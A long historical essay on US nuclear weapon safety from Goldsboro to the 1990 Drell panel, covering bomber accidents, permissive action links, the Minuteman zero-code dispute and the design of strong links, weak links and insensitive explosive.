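In a film that Sandia made for its own staff in 2010, an engineer mentions "some 30-some incidents" in which people or faults had inadvertently operated ready/safe switches. According to Weaver, loose or shorted wires could supply the voltage, and so could a crew member who bumped the control or played with it out of boredom. Jones knew of several weapons that had flown with the switch on "arm".

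### Did the safeguard work?

According to Stevens in the Sandia film, some people can say that the bomb worked exactly as designed, while others can say that "all but one switch operated, and that one switch prevented the nuclear detonation".

The first reading has some merit beyond reassuring officials. The arm/safe switch was there to prevent detonation unless the crew chose to arm the bomb. The crew had not chosen to, and the bomb did not detonate. Several of the components that operated were never meant to distinguish an accident from an attack. The pressure switch detects a fall and the timer protects the bomber, and both worked as designed. Only the safing pins clearly failed, so Jones's count of three failed safeguards out of four overstates how badly the bomb malfunctioned.

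This defence also exposes a weakness in the design, because a device that closes whenever the bomb falls protects against accidents only while the bomb is still in the aircraft. Donnell, writing at Sandia fifty years later, concludes that an accident may mimic the flight environment. At Goldsboro, the pressure switch, timer and batteries all responded to the same fall. The Joint Chiefs had reassured themselves in 1958 with four separate control mechanisms, but one broken wing left only a single independent barrier.

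Nobody could say how reliable that barrier was. The film omits how many switches were in service and for how long, so its thirty-odd incidents cannot be converted into a failure rate. Two switches staying on "safe" is also weak evidence of reliability. If a breakup had a one-in-five chance of driving each switch to "arm", independently of the other, both would still have stayed on "safe" 64% of the time.

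Jones's conclusion therefore seems better supported than Bickelman's reassurance. The switch worked, but it was too vulnerable to be the last protection on bombs that flew every day. The claim that the first bomb nearly exploded that night has less support, because no investigator found evidence that stray voltage had reached the arming line. That bomb was one fault away from a multi-megaton explosion, but the probability of that fault was unknown.

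### Palomares and Thule

Airborne alert continued for seven more years. In January 1966 a B-52 on alert collided with its tanker over the coastal village of Palomares in Spain, killing seven crew members. The bomber carried four hydrogen bombs. According to Weaver, searchers recovered one on land and another from the Mediterranean on 7 April, and the high explosive in the other two went off when they hit the ground. The National Security Archive says three exploded, which cannot be right if two of the four were recovered.

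The two blasts at Palomares were not nuclear, but they scattered plutonium. Strauss had warned in 1958 that a crash might do this. The United States shipped home about 1,400 tons of contaminated soil and vegetation. Its officials would neither confirm nor deny where nuclear weapons were, and the Spanish government wanted the nuclear side of the accident kept out of the news. Air Force press officers had to resort to telling reporters that "the thing that is not a bomb" was still missing. After the bomb was recovered, the Pentagon put it on display.

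That March the *New York Times* carried military assurances about accidental nuclear explosions, including one that the chances were "so remote that they can be ruled out completely". Three years earlier, McNamara had told officials in private that the possibility remained despite their best efforts.

On 21 January 1968 a fire aboard another B-52 forced its crew to bail out near Thule Air Base in Greenland, a Danish territory. Six of the seven men survived. The bomber hit a frozen bay about seven miles from the runway, and its four bombs broke up and burned. Cleanup crews removed some 237,000 cubic feet of contaminated ice, snow and water, along with crash debris. They never found one uranium component, roughly the size of a marshal's baton. A BBC report later suggested that a whole bomb was missing, but the National Security Archive finds the Danish scholar Svend Aage Christensen's case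 against that claim convincing.

The aircraft was there to guard against false alarms. Thule had a radar station that watched for Soviet missiles, and SAC kept a B-52 flying over it around the clock. If the station went silent, the crew could tell headquarters whether the cause was an attack or a breakdown. Putting hydrogen bombs on that aircraft partly defeated the purpose, because an accidental nuclear explosion at Thule could have silenced both the station and the bomber, just as a Soviet attack would.

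### Why the armed flights stopped

The Pentagon ended armed airborne alert the day after the Thule crash, seven years after Goldsboro. In *Ghosts in the Machine* (Arms Control Wonk, 2013), the arms control analyst Michael Krepon attributes the absence of an explosion between the two crashes partly to "plain dumb luck".

Judged by what might have happened, the Goldsboro crash was the strongest reason to end airborne alert, but it had little public effect. Newspapers reported that the two nuclear weapons were "unarmed" and that there was no immediate danger of a nuclear explosion. Investigators found no contamination, and the details stayed secret. SAC itself seems to have forgotten the accident, since its official 1988 history wrongly stated that the alert had been without incident until 1966.

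The crashes at Palomares and Thule left plutonium in two other countries, and the United States had to clean it up in public and negotiate over it. By 1968 it also had more missiles in silos and on submarines, so it depended less on airborne bombers to survive a surprise attack. That probably made the flights easier to give up. The two accidents prompted a review of weapon safety, and stricter design standards followed.

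Loaded bombers on the ground and missiles in silos were still on alert, and accidents had happened there too. At a Minuteman missile site in South Dakota on 5 December 1964, technicians repeatedly removed and reinserted a fuse during a check. This set off a small rocket that knocked the warhead loose, and the warhead fell about 75 feet to the silo floor. The National Security Archive reports that Sandia's engineers also worried about the recovery, because static electricity from the crane might have triggered a detonation. Three days later, during a practice alert in Indiana, the jet blast from another aircraft helped push a B-58 bomber off an icy taxiway. The bomber struck a concrete electrical box and caught fire, and parts of the five nuclear weapons on board burned.

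## Locks on the weapons: permissive action links, 1960 to 1977

The bombers that crashed in the 1960s had American crews, but the United States had also put nuclear bombs on aircraft in Western Europe whose pilots answered to other governments. Under Quick Reaction Alert, squadrons in several NATO countries each kept four fighter-bombers loaded with American bombs and ready to take off within minutes. In principle, nobody could use those bombs without the American president's authority, but very little physically stopped an allied pilot from taking off with one.

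Harold Agnew, a Los Alamos physicist who later became the laboratory's director, toured the bases in late 1960 with Congress's Joint Committee on Atomic Energy. In a 2005 interview for the UNLV Nevada Test Site Oral History Project, he described meeting the American guard at one base, an eighteen- or nineteen-year-old soldier with a rifle. Agnew asked the guard what he would do if the four pilots came out and got into their aircraft, and decided that the whole arrangement was ridiculous. Agnew's own account includes neither line from the better-known version of the story, in which the sentry answers that he would shoot the pilot and Agnew tells him to shoot the bomb instead.

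A State Department observer who inspected allied bases in April 1962 was just as worried. The observer wrote in *Operation of NATO Stockpile Program* (1962) that allied forces "could easily help themselves" to weapons already fitted to aircraft and missiles, and that the United States had no effective plan to stop them. The Americans at air force sites were custodians who kept account of the weapons and carried pistols for self-defence. The allied unit supplied all the guards. Yet in August 1961 the State and Defense departments had defended the arrangement as legal, partly by arguing that Americans controlled access to the weapons.

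The same observer visited launch sites for Jupiters, medium-range missiles the United States had supplied to Italy and Turkey. Each site had three missiles standing upright with their warheads attached, fifteen minutes from launch. An American officer wore the keys that allowed crews to fuel and fire them. But the Americans could not reach the warheads unless the host country's crew lowered the missiles, so the observer called American custody "essentially symbolic". About two years earlier, the United States had assured the Soviet Union that Americans alone had custody.

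### A lock inside the bomb

Agnew proposed an electronic lock inside each weapon, and Bradbury, still the director of Los Alamos, forwarded the idea to the Atomic Energy Commission in January 1961. A small receiver deep inside the weapon would keep the arming circuit open until it received the right code. Agnew and Donald Cotter, a Sandia engineer, built a prototype and demonstrated it to the Joint Committee. It did not work properly and showed a green light instead of the planned red one, so Agnew waited to see which light appeared and then explained it as though nothing were wrong. The committee backed the project.

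The permissive action link was first called the "prohibited action link", according to *Permissive Action Links and the History of Public Key Cryptography* (Bellovin, 2004). Steven Bellovin, a computer security researcher, reconstructed the history of these locks from public and declassified sources.

Agnew remembered officers complaining that the lock showed a lack of trust in them and asking what would happen if the code never came. He replied that they were not supposed to attack without an order, and that a code was a better kind of order. This is a good answer as long as somebody survives to send the order. Eisenhower had not been willing to assume that when he predelegated authority.

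Major General John Stevenson of the Air Force saw, as most of his colleagues had not, that locks would let him spread out his weapons without worrying about somebody using them. He had to keep unlocked weapons together under guard, where an enemy might destroy many of them at once. Bellovin reports that this argument eventually won the generals over, because locked weapons could go near the front line without giving Soviet troops usable bombs if they overran it.

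The PAL could therefore help with both halves of the always/never dilemma, by making weapons harder to misuse and harder to destroy. But moving locked weapons closer to the front gives up some of the security that the lock provides. Members of the Joint Committee instead recommended pulling weapons back, so that commanders facing defeat would not fire them on their own initiative, according to a National Security Archive summary reprinted by OpEdNews. They also doubted whether the United States still legally possessed the bombs on allied aircraft.

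### Kennedy's order

On 6 June 1962 President Kennedy ordered locks for all nuclear weapons assigned to NATO commands, whether American or allied forces would deliver them. The order was the White House's *National Security Action Memorandum No. 160* (1962), usually called NSAM 160. An attached paper by Jerome Wiesner, Kennedy's science adviser, set out five options. The cheapest covered only the Jupiter missiles and the allied aircraft on alert, and would cost about $3 million and take until June 1963. Kennedy chose the broadest, which would cost about $23 million and take until August 1964.

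Wiesner distinguished four purposes a lock might serve: stopping one deranged individual, satisfying the legal and political requirement of American control, preventing American or allied troops from using weapons without authority in a crisis or a battle, and making weapons useless to an organised group or a foreign power that seized them. He thought the available equipment would probably be decisive against a deranged individual and would deter unauthorised use by troops. It could not fully protect a captured weapon, which would need a way to destroy itself if anyone tampered with the lock. He left the legal question to others.

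The equipment was a compromise. Most bombs and longer-range missiles would get an electromechanical lock that needed a preset number. Some bombs could not easily take one, so technicians would cover the socket for the arming plug with a mechanical combination lock. For these bombs, and for short-range missiles and artillery shells, the plugs would go into safes that could destroy their contents. The Davy Crockett, a nuclear weapon small enough for infantry to fire, was too small for any of the locks.

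Wiesner also addressed the fear that locks would make weapons unreliable. The devices were simple and would not themselves make the weapons less reliable, but a crew without the number could not fire. Wiesner called this a problem of communication and management, and thought any channel that could carry a launch order could also carry the number. If relying on that channel seemed too risky, headquarters could give the number to the American custodian at the base. The weapons would then be as ready as before, but Wiesner acknowledged that control over them would return to what it had been before the locks.

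The Jupiter missiles in Turkey did not yet have the locks at the time of the Cuban missile crisis that October. On Kennedy's instructions, the Joint Chiefs ordered the American commander there to destroy the missiles rather than let anyone fire them without the president's permission. In March 1963, the United States National Security Council's *Assignment of Highest National Priority to Project PAL* (1963) gave the programme top priority for resources.

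### How the locks developed

The exact workings of PALs remain secret, but published accounts describe the main stages.

| Type | Code length | What it added |
|---|---|---|
| Mechanical lock | 3 digits, later more | Longer versions let two people each hold half the combination |
| Category A | 4 digits | An electromechanical switch for missiles, which crews opened with a portable device |
| Category B | 4 digits | A version for bombs that a crew could operate from the cockpit; later models limited the number of tries |
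| Category C | 6 digits | A longer code, with limited tries |
| Category D | 6 digits | Separate codes for training, for disabling the weapon and for unlocking groups of weapons |
| Category F | 12 digits | Disables the weapon after too many wrong codes |

Dividing a combination between two people is called split knowledge. It applies the two-person rule to information, since neither person can open the lock alone.

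Limiting the number of tries makes even a fairly short code useful. Without a limit, a patient person would eventually find the code. If a lock allowed five attempts, for example, someone guessing at random would have a one in 2,000 chance of opening it with a four-digit code, one in 200,000 with six digits and one in 200 billion with twelve.

The designers worried more about someone tampering with the lock than about someone guessing the code. From 1961, scientists at the Livermore laboratory in California worked on a weapon that would disable itself if anyone interfered with its lock. By 1964 they had shown that the idea worked, and it went into categories D and F. A disabled weapon has to go back to the factory before anyone can use it. This protection makes the "always" requirement harder to meet, because a false trigger would disable a good weapon.

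Opinions differ on how secure the locks are. In *Assuring Control of Nuclear Weapons* (1987), Peter Stein and Peter Feaver reported the belief that even a thief with the drawings and the skills of a national laboratory could not detonate a modern weapon without its code. Gerald Miller, a retired admiral, had told Congress in 1976 only that PALs made unauthorised use less likely. Agnew, who claimed the idea as his own, thought in 2005 that a lock would delay people, but that those with long enough access to a weapon could get past it. These accounts may refer to different generations of lock.

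A PAL would not have helped at Goldsboro, because PALs prevent unauthorized use and nobody on that B-52 was trying to arm a bomb. The PALs on an alert bomber might well have been unlocked anyway. On the later B-1, ground crews unlocked them before an alert aircraft took off, and a separate coded switch on the aircraft prevented the weapons' release until an order came. Protection against detonation in a crash had to come from other parts, such as strong links, which are switches that stay open unless they receive a specific signal.

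### Weapons without locks

Wiesner had expected the work in Europe to end in August 1964. Ten years later, during an armed conflict between two NATO members, presumably Greece and Turkey over Cyprus, the defence secretary, James Schlesinger, learned that many of the short-range nuclear weapons overseas still had no PALs. Some local commanders wanted to get hold of the weapons, and Bellovin describes an apparent stand-off over them between the army and the air force of one of the two countries. Accounts of the episode are second-hand and do not quite agree. If they are broadly right, this was the danger that had alarmed Agnew in 1960, on a larger scale.

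It took about two more years to fit PALs to the remaining weapons. Even then, the locks varied widely in quality. In 1981, about half of the American nuclear weapons in Europe still had mechanical combination locks, which officials had approved in 1962 as a stopgap.

The navy mostly did not use permissive action links. Its weapons were at sea, where capture was unlikely and no foreign troops had charge of them, and messages to submarines were slow. According to Bellovin, the extremely low frequency radio that reaches a submerged submarine carries about one bit a minute, so a twelve-digit code, which is about 40 bits, would take about 40 minutes to send. The navy relied instead on procedures that required several keys and the participation of most of the crew. Coded control over submarine launches came later and was in place by 1997.

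Kennedy's order also did not cover SAC's bombers and long-range missiles in the United States. General Horace Wade, who served under Power, later admitted he had worried that Power "was not stable" and could launch the force. Locks on allied aircraft in Germany did not address that risk. The United States Department of Defense's *Permissive link for Minuteman* (1963) records that in August 1963 officials put off deciding whether to apply PALs to Minuteman, the main land-based missile, until they had studied a feasibility report.

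### The code 00000000

In 2004 Bruce Blair, a former Minuteman launch officer who had become a critic of American launch procedures, claimed in a column that the missiles' secret unlock code had long been eight zeros. HuffPost and many other outlets repeated the claim in 2013. The House Armed Services Committee asked whether it was true. According to Nextgov's *Pentagon Insists Nuclear Missile Launch Code Was Never '00000000'* (2014), the military answered that such a code had "never been used to enable" a Minuteman missile.

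Blair (2015) replied by citing the manuals. To fire a Minuteman, the crew first enabled the missiles, which prepared them to recognise a launch command, and then turned their keys. The panel for enabling the missiles had eight small wheels, and the 1973 manual gives their normal setting as 00000000. In the firing checklist, a crew member turns a switch to "enable", and there is no step for entering a code or changing the wheels. Blair adds that crews had to make sure the wheels were at zero as part of the checklist.

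A manual of March 1978 gives a different normal setting and adds a checklist step in which a crew member inserts an unlock code. An official history of SAC for 1977 explains the change. SAC wanted to save money by using fewer launch crews. The remaining officers would be on duty more often, so it wanted to let one of the two sleep during a shift. Blair says that crews had been doing so for years, against the two-person rule. To make up for relaxing the rule, a programme called Rivet Save involved "removing the launch enable code" from the launch centre. The code would then arrive only with a launch order.

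Blair's evidence has a small gap. The 1973 manual is for the Minuteman II and the 1978 manual is for the Minuteman III, so some of the differences between them might come from the change of model. The SAC history largely closes this gap, because SAC could not have removed the code from the launch centres in 1977 unless it was already there.

The denial may be true in a narrow sense, if the Air Force did not count a row of zeros as a code or meant that nobody had ever enabled a missile for a real launch. Commonplace Facts (2020) quotes another part of the reply, which says that crews need codes stored outside their launch centres. That describes the system after 1977, and Blair says the reply did not mention that anything had changed. The evidence favours Blair on the main point, because before 1977 the crews had everything they needed to enable their missiles.

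The evidence is weaker for another part of the popular story, that generals set the code to zeros to get around Kennedy's order to install PALs. That order, NSAM 160, covered weapons assigned to NATO, and the Department of Defense was still undecided about Minuteman a year later. According to Nextgov, Blair originally charged that the Air Force had violated the spirit of Kennedy's directive.

Bellovin (2004) pointed out in *The secret code is 00000000* that the Minuteman panel was not a PAL. A PAL is part of the weapon and stays with it, whereas the Minuteman system controlled the missile. It could stop a crew from launching but could not protect a warhead removed from the missile. Bellovin was not surprised by a code of all zeros, given how much the Pentagon feared that a fault or a lost code would leave its missiles useless.

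Bellovin also argued that PALs had nothing to do with American launch officers, because they were meant to keep weapons from allies and Soviet troops. He was right about Minuteman crews, but his claim is too sweeping about Americans in general. Wiesner had listed unauthorised use by "our own or allied military forces" among the dangers, and Kennedy's order covered both American and allied units in Europe.

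Codes did not protect against faults in the launch equipment either. In a 1962 Minuteman checklist, one alarm meant that about half the conditions for a launch had been met, so one more error or fault could start the countdown. The crew could then hold off an accidental launch for about two hours and forty minutes by recalibrating the missile. After that, according to Blair, the only measure left was to park a truck on the silo lid and hope it would fall in and crush the missile.

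### Who holds the key

A coded lock restrains only people who do not have the code. Minuteman crews had it until 1977, so the enable panel did not restrain them. Launching still required two people to turn keys, which was a real obstacle, but it depended on the second person refusing. The panel became a barrier once SAC kept the code somewhere else. Bombers received coded switches at about the same time. In Europe, when the custodian carried the code, a PAL restrained the allied pilot but not the custodian.

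After the Soviet Union broke up in 1991, Ukraine had nuclear weapons it could not fire. The stockpile on its territory was the world's third largest, but Russia controlled the locks and the command system. Ukraine agreed to give up the weapons in 1994.

American presidents carry a card with codes that prove who is giving an order but do not unlock the weapons. Jimmy Carter's card once went to the dry cleaners, and the FBI took Ronald Reagan's along with his clothes after he was shot in 1981. Bellovin notes that the PAL codes, which unlock the weapons, are kept in encrypted form at air force bases. Keeping the two sets of codes separate makes it harder for a thief to use a stolen card or for an officer to use a stolen bomb, but it does not protect against a president who sends a valid order by mistake.

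### Sharing the locks

An unauthorised launch by another country could be as dangerous to the United States as one of its own, so American officials had some reason to help rivals lock up their weapons. *Keep Your Enemies Safer* (2024), by the political scientist Jeffrey Ding, examines when they did so. Ding argues that it depended on how complex the technology was and how far the experts on each side trusted one another. An engineer can explain the idea of a coded lock in a conversation, but a modern PAL is closely tied to the design of the warhead, and teaching others to build one takes long contact between weapons designers. The country giving help may reveal how its own warheads work, and the country receiving it has to let foreigners learn about its arsenal.

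Agnew recalled that the early PAL technology was unclassified when China first acquired the bomb in 1964, and suggested helping China at that point. In 1971 the United States offered PALs to the Soviet Union. Bellovin reports that the Soviets declined, preferring "people watching people who watched still other people", and divided control among the military, the KGB and a political officer. By the time the Soviet Union collapsed, it had some technical locks of its own, as the Ukrainian case shows.

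France received indirect help in the early 1970s. To stay within the legal limits on sharing weapons technology, American scientists reportedly listened to French colleagues describe their work and told them when they were on the wrong track. This method, known as negative guidance, let the Americans help without sharing their own designs. It required a good deal of trust, because the French had to explain their designs first.

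China asked for help with PALs in the early 1990s, when the American versions had become far more complex, and the Clinton administration refused because it feared revealing too much about American warheads. The refusal fits Ding's account well, but a government that distrusted China might also have refused to share a simple lock.

Sharing the technology with Pakistan and India, which both tested weapons in 1998, also faced a legal obstacle. In 2005 Agnew urged Linton Brooks, then head of the American nuclear weapons agency, to offer it to them. In his view, the leader of Pakistan did not really have a nuclear weapon, because "some sergeant has it". Brooks answered that government lawyers thought such help would violate the Non-Proliferation Treaty, under which neither country counts as a nuclear-weapon state. Agnew thought this absurd, since neither had signed the treaty and both already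 had the bomb.

A Pakistani brigadier had assured Agnew that control was good because Pakistan kept its warheads apart from its missiles. The United States had also relied on separation in the 1940s, but Agnew worried that somebody could drive off with a detached warhead in a pickup truck. Pakistani officials were wary of American locks, which might contain a hidden switch that let the United States disable the weapons. *The New York Times* reported in 2007 that the United States had instead spent about $100 million since 2001 on helicopters, night-vision equipment, detectors and training for Pakistan's nuclear guards. By then, according to American officials, Pakistan had developed its own coded locks.

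RAND's *How Might the United States Engage with China on AI Security* (2025) concludes from the PAL case that earlier contact between experts can make later cooperation possible, and applies this lesson to AI. Such contact between the United States and China on nuclear security has become rare. The two governments opened a joint nuclear security centre outside Beijing in 2016, but rivalry has derailed the official work, according to NTI (2026), a non-profit organisation concerned with nuclear threats. Specialists from the two countries met at the centre in July 2026 through an unofficial dialogue that NTI helped to organise.

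## Designing warheads to fail safely, 1968 to 1992

Coded locks dealt with misuse rather than accidents. In 1968 the Department of Defense set numerical limits on the probability of an accidental nuclear detonation. Carl Walske, who chaired the department's liaison committee with the Atomic Energy Commission, set out these limits in letters to the commission that March and April. *The Enhanced Nuclear Detonation Safety Theme* (Wolfgang, 2012) presents the "Walske criteria" as a response to the crashes at Palomares and Thule. Stevens dates the work on them to 1967 and 1968, so it had probably begun before Thule.

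Earlier attempts to state an acceptable risk had been inconsistent. Weaver describes a Pentagon study that assumed the public would tolerate accidental nuclear explosions about as often as major natural disasters. It recommended a limit of one in 100,000 a year for hydrogen bombs and one in 125 a year for atomic bombs. By the late 1960s some agencies were calculating the chance of a detonation given that an accident had happened, while others multiplied that by the chance of the accident. A figure might cover one weapon or all of them, over a year or a weapon's lifetime.

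### What the numbers measure

Walske's letters fixed the units.

| Circumstances | Limit on the chance of a nuclear detonation | Unit |
|---|---|---|
| Normal storage and operation | 1 in 1,000,000,000 | Per weapon, over its whole lifetime |
| Accident | 1 in 1,000,000 | Per weapon, each time an accident exposes it |
| High explosive detonates at one point | 1 in 1,000,000 of a yield above four pounds of TNT | Per detonation of that kind |

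The first two limits apply only until the weapon receives its prearm signal. For a missile warhead, that signal was the acceleration of launch, so the limits do not cover a missile launched by mistake. For the third, Walske required the nuclear design itself to provide one-point safety, which ruled out the added mechanical devices that some earlier weapons had relied on.

A weapon must remain in full working order under normal conditions, but it isn't expected to work after abnormal ones, such as a fire, a crash or a lightning strike. This distinction partly eases the always/never dilemma. Because the owner doesn't need the weapon to work after a fire, designers can build one that a fire will ruin.

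The 1987 Sandia review by R. N. Brodie appears to give a different standard. According to the National Security Archive's summary, the yearly risk of a detonation, in normal or abnormal conditions, was to be no more than one in a million for an arsenal of ten thousand weapons or more. The two standards are consistent if weapons last long enough and accidents are rare enough. In normal conditions, a lifetime risk of one in a billion for each of 10,000 weapons adds up to one in 100,000. Over a ten-year lifetime, that is one in a million per year. Wolfgang gives lifetimes of up to 30 years or more, and at 30 years the yearly risk would be about one in three million.

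The yearly risk from accidents depends on how many weapons are involved. If one weapon a year is in an accident, the risk under Walske's limit is one in a million, which matches Brodie's figure. The United States counted 32 nuclear weapon accidents between 1950 and 1980, or about one a year, but several involved more than one weapon. The Thule crash involved four, so weapons that only just met Walske's limit would have added a risk of four in a million that year. Brodie's figure therefore looks like a goal for the whole stockpile, which Walske's limits would roughly achieve. Reading it as a yearly limit for each weapon would make it 10,000 times looser.

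Counting risk weapon by weapon also leaves out the possibility that one weapon sets off another. Los Alamos looked into this in 1960 and again in 1975, when a letter warned that "there may be a problem". Engineers called this problem POPCORN, because the weapons on a bomber or in a store might go off one after another. The blast from a neighbouring weapon could strike the explosive at more than one point, so one-point safety might not cover it.

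### Keeping stray power out

In 1968 Sandia set up a group, led by the engineer Stan Spray, to study how weapons behave in accidents. The results shocked even the group's members. In fires, circuit boards melted and shorted, and wires from opposite sides of a warhead came into contact. Impacts or stray signals could force switches closed. Charred plastic and melted solder could carry current around an undamaged safety switch.

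Spray's group looked for a design that would stay safe even in accidents nobody had thought of, because no list of possible accidents would ever be complete. The 1964 fire on the icy taxiway in Indiana, for example, had exposed five weapons to severe cold and then intense heat, a combination that, according to Wolfgang, their designers had not anticipated. By 1972 Sandia had such a design, called Enhanced Nuclear Detonation Safety, or ENDS. The first weapon to carry it, a version of the B61 bomb, entered the stockpile in 1977.

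In ENDS, a metal barrier surrounds the parts needed for detonation, creating a space called the exclusion region. The barrier keeps out electricity, much as a car's body protects the driver from lightning. Power can enter only through small openings covered by two mechanical switches called strong links. Both must close, one in response to a coded signal from the crew and the other in response to the motion of the weapon's flight.

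The crew's signal is the main advance on the older arm/safe switches, which any stray 28-volt supply could close. It is a pattern called the unique signal, and in later versions it has 24 elements of two kinds in a fixed order. One wrong element locks the switch open. A random string of 24 would match about once in 17 million tries. Designers also avoided patterns with repetition or symmetry, because faults aren't random and a loose wire may well make and break contact in a regular rhythm. The weapon does not hold the pattern until the crew arms it, so no fault inside the weapon can release the pattern early.

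The unique signal only has to differ from anything an accident might produce, so it is not secret, unlike the code of a permissive action link, which a thief must not be able to find out.

A severe enough fire will eventually weaken a strong link, and current might then get through. ENDS therefore includes a weak link, a part that the weapon needs to detonate and that fails at a much lower temperature, such as a capacitor in the firing circuit. Wolfgang compares the two to a steel lock and an ice cream bar, because the ice cream melts long before the lock softens. Engineers call this the thermal race. The weak link has to fail first, so they put the two kinds of link close together, where the same fire heats both.

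### Multiplying one in a thousand

Nobody can realistically run enough tests to show that a switch fails less than once in a million times. Wolfgang estimates that this would take tens or hundreds of thousands of parts, far more than anyone would make for the weapons themselves. If anything, that estimate is too low, because showing a failure rate below one in a million with 95% confidence takes about three million trials without a failure, compared with about 3,000 for a rate below one in a thousand.

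The designers therefore combined several switches. *Nuclear Weapons Safety* (1990), a report to the House Armed Services Committee by an expert panel under the physicist Sidney Drell, gives the calculation. Tests and analysis gave confidence that a single switch, called a strong link, would fail less than once in a thousand across a wide range of accidents. The chance of two failing together is then 0.001 × 0.001, or one in a million. In normal conditions, a third switch of the same quality lowers the chance to one in a billion. Engineers assume that an accident may destroy the third switch, so the one-in-a-million limit for accidents depends on the other two.

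As with any switches in series, the two links' failure rates can be multiplied only if the failures are independent. If they aren't, the second rate has to be replaced by the chance that the second link fails in an accident where the first already has. If that chance is one in ten, the chance that both fail is 0.001 × 0.1, or one in 10,000, which is a hundred times the limit. To meet the limit, the second link has to hold in 999 out of 1,000 accidents in which the first fails. These are likely to be the worst accidents, and tests under milder conditions show little about how the second link will perform in them.

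ENDS handles common causes of failure better than a pair of identical switches would, because no single stray signal should close both links. Fire is the most obvious common cause, and the weak link is largely meant for it. That still leaves other accidents, such as a fire that heats the parts unevenly or an impact that crushes them in an unexpected order. Weaver acknowledges that true independence is harder to achieve in more complex weapons.

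ENDS also does not prevent an impact from detonating the high explosive directly and scattering plutonium. To reduce that risk, the laboratories developed insensitive high explosive, which entered the stockpile in 1979. According to the Drell panel, conventional explosive can detonate on impact at about 100 miles an hour, while the insensitive kind needs about 1,200. A charge of roughly a thousandth of an ounce can set off the conventional kind, while the insensitive kind takes more than four ounces. Insensitive explosive has only about two-thirds as much energy per pound, so a warhead needs more of it and is heavier and bulkier for the same yield.

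### The older weapons

New weapons could have these features from the start, but thousands of older ones were already in service. In November 1974 Glenn Fowler, a vice president of Sandia, wrote to the Atomic Energy Commission about the nuclear weapons carried by aircraft. Sandia National Laboratories' *Final Development Report for the B61-7 Bomb* (1985) reprints the letter. Designers had expected most of these weapons to spend long periods in storage, with a few short journeys, but since the early 1960s many had been on alert. Fowler wrote that none of the types then in the stockpile met current safety requirements for accidents. He recommended that the government retire seven types or fit them with the new safety devices, and replace several others with newer bombs.

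The Pentagon and the commission responded with what Stevens called "mostly delaying actions". Sandia's staff began showing visitors a board of burned and crushed weapon parts. According to the National Security Archive, defence officials saw this as an attack on their management of the stockpile, and Stevens wrote that they reacted so angrily that "their comments defied reason". One of these officials was Donald Cotter, who had helped Agnew build the first permissive action link and now chaired the committee that Walske had led.

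A formal review of the whole stockpile followed in 1975 and 1976. Brodie later wrote that, for every weapon, there were accidents in which the reviewers could not predict the threshold for a nuclear detonation, or even show by analysis "how 'unsafe' a weapon was". The older safety devices did not fail predictably, so the reviewers had no figure to compare with Walske's limits.

Senior officials decided against replacing the entire U.S. stockpile. They reasoned that, because no weapon had ever detonated by accident, they could commission more studies and improve safety gradually as better weapons arrived.

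Replacing all the old weapons at once would have been expensive and would have weakened the deterrent in the meantime. Some modifications also meant sending weapons back to the factory, which risked an accident on each journey. But the officials' main argument for patience, the weapons' clean record, was poor. Schlosser counts 23 weapons that fires had reached directly without causing a nuclear detonation. Even if each fire had a one-in-twenty chance of causing one, there would be about a 31% chance that none of the 23 weapons detonated. Walske's limit is 50,000 times stricter than one in twenty, so this record could not show that the old weapons met it or even came close.

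Sandia's engineers were disturbed by what they saw as a "laissez-faire" approach and began to rank the weapons by urgency. They marked four as "time urgent" because of the danger of a nuclear detonation. Brodie proposed a remedy for each in a plan he drew up in November 1977.

| Weapon | What it was | Proposed remedy |
|---|---|---|
| B28 | Bomb | Interim electrical safety modification |
| B53 | Very large bomb | Removal from normal peacetime alert |
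| Genie | Rocket for shooting down bombers, fired from aircraft | No loading onto aircraft in peacetime |
| Nike Hercules | Anti-aircraft missile, fired from the ground | Electrical safety modification |

Two of the remedies changed only the weapons' location, which made them safer but less ready for use. The Department of Defense accepted Sandia's recommendations in principle in 1979. Brodie credited the changes that followed with an "improved safety position" but still listed the same four weapons as a concern. In 1987 the Reagan administration kept the B53 in service because it wanted a bomb that could threaten deeply buried targets. The Nike Hercules warheads and the strategic version of the B28 were not fully retired until 1989.

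A presidential task group under Judge William Clark reviewed the delay in 1985. It noted that engineers had identified technical improvements in 1973 and found it "distressing that it took until 1984 to begin modifying weapons".

### The explosion at Damascus

Brodie's plan also covered the Titan II missile's nine-megaton warhead, which was closely related to the B53 bomb. Technicians were to modify these warheads during fiscal years 1979 and 1980, finishing by 30 September 1980. If the Clark group's date of 1984 is right, they had not begun by that deadline.

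That September, an Air Force repairman working on a Titan II in its silo near Damascus, Arkansas, dropped a heavy wrench socket. The socket rolled off the platform, fell about seventy feet, bounced and struck the missile, and fuel began to leak from a pressurised tank. About eight and a half hours later, on 19 September, the fuel vapour in the silo exploded, killing one person and seriously injuring others. Blair writes that the blast threw the warhead a thousand feet into the air and that it landed nearby. Recovery crews found it intact, and no radioactive material had escaped.

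Blair estimates that a nuclear detonation there would have directly killed or injured a few thousand people in the area. Fallout could have killed hundreds of thousands more, depending on the weather, and might have covered Little Rock, the state capital, within hours.

The old warhead at Damascus did not detonate when the missile under it exploded, and its designers deserve credit for that, but the accident was only a single trial. A warhead with a one-in-ten chance of detonating in such a blast would still get through it nine times out of ten, so the accident doesn't show whether this warhead was fairly dangerous or met Walske's limit. Better switches inside the warhead would not have prevented the explosion, which began when a dropped tool hit a thin-skinned missile full of fuel.

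### The Drell panel

By 1988 a review group at the Department of Energy, which had inherited the weapons laboratories, had concluded that "attention to safety has waned". The SRAM-A, a short-range missile that B-52s carried on ground alert, finally drew public notice. Its warhead was among those Fowler had wanted to retire or refit in 1974. Stevens describes senior officials taking "evasive actions" when engineers raised the subject. Then Senator John Glenn took an interest, the directors of the laboratories testified to Congress, and the *Washington Post* published the story. In June 1990 the defence secretary, Richard Cheney, took the missile off alert bombers, and by the end of the year he had banned loading it in peacetime.

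The Drell panel reported to the House Armed Services Committee that December. It found ENDS in 52% of the stockpile and insensitive explosive in 25%. The weapons without ENDS did not meet the standards Walske had set 22 years earlier. The panel did not think it was enough to take the SRAM-A and similar weapons off alert and keep them in reserve, because crews would load them in a crisis, under great stress.

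New calculations had also weakened confidence in some nuclear designs. Earlier computers could model an accidental explosion in only two dimensions. During the previous three years, the laboratories had used machines at least a hundred times as powerful to model it in three, and found that the older models had sometimes been misleading. For some warheads, the risk of an accidental nuclear detonation was greater than anyone had believed. Testing a strong link could not have revealed this, because the error was in the physics that designers had used to judge what would happen once the explosive went off.

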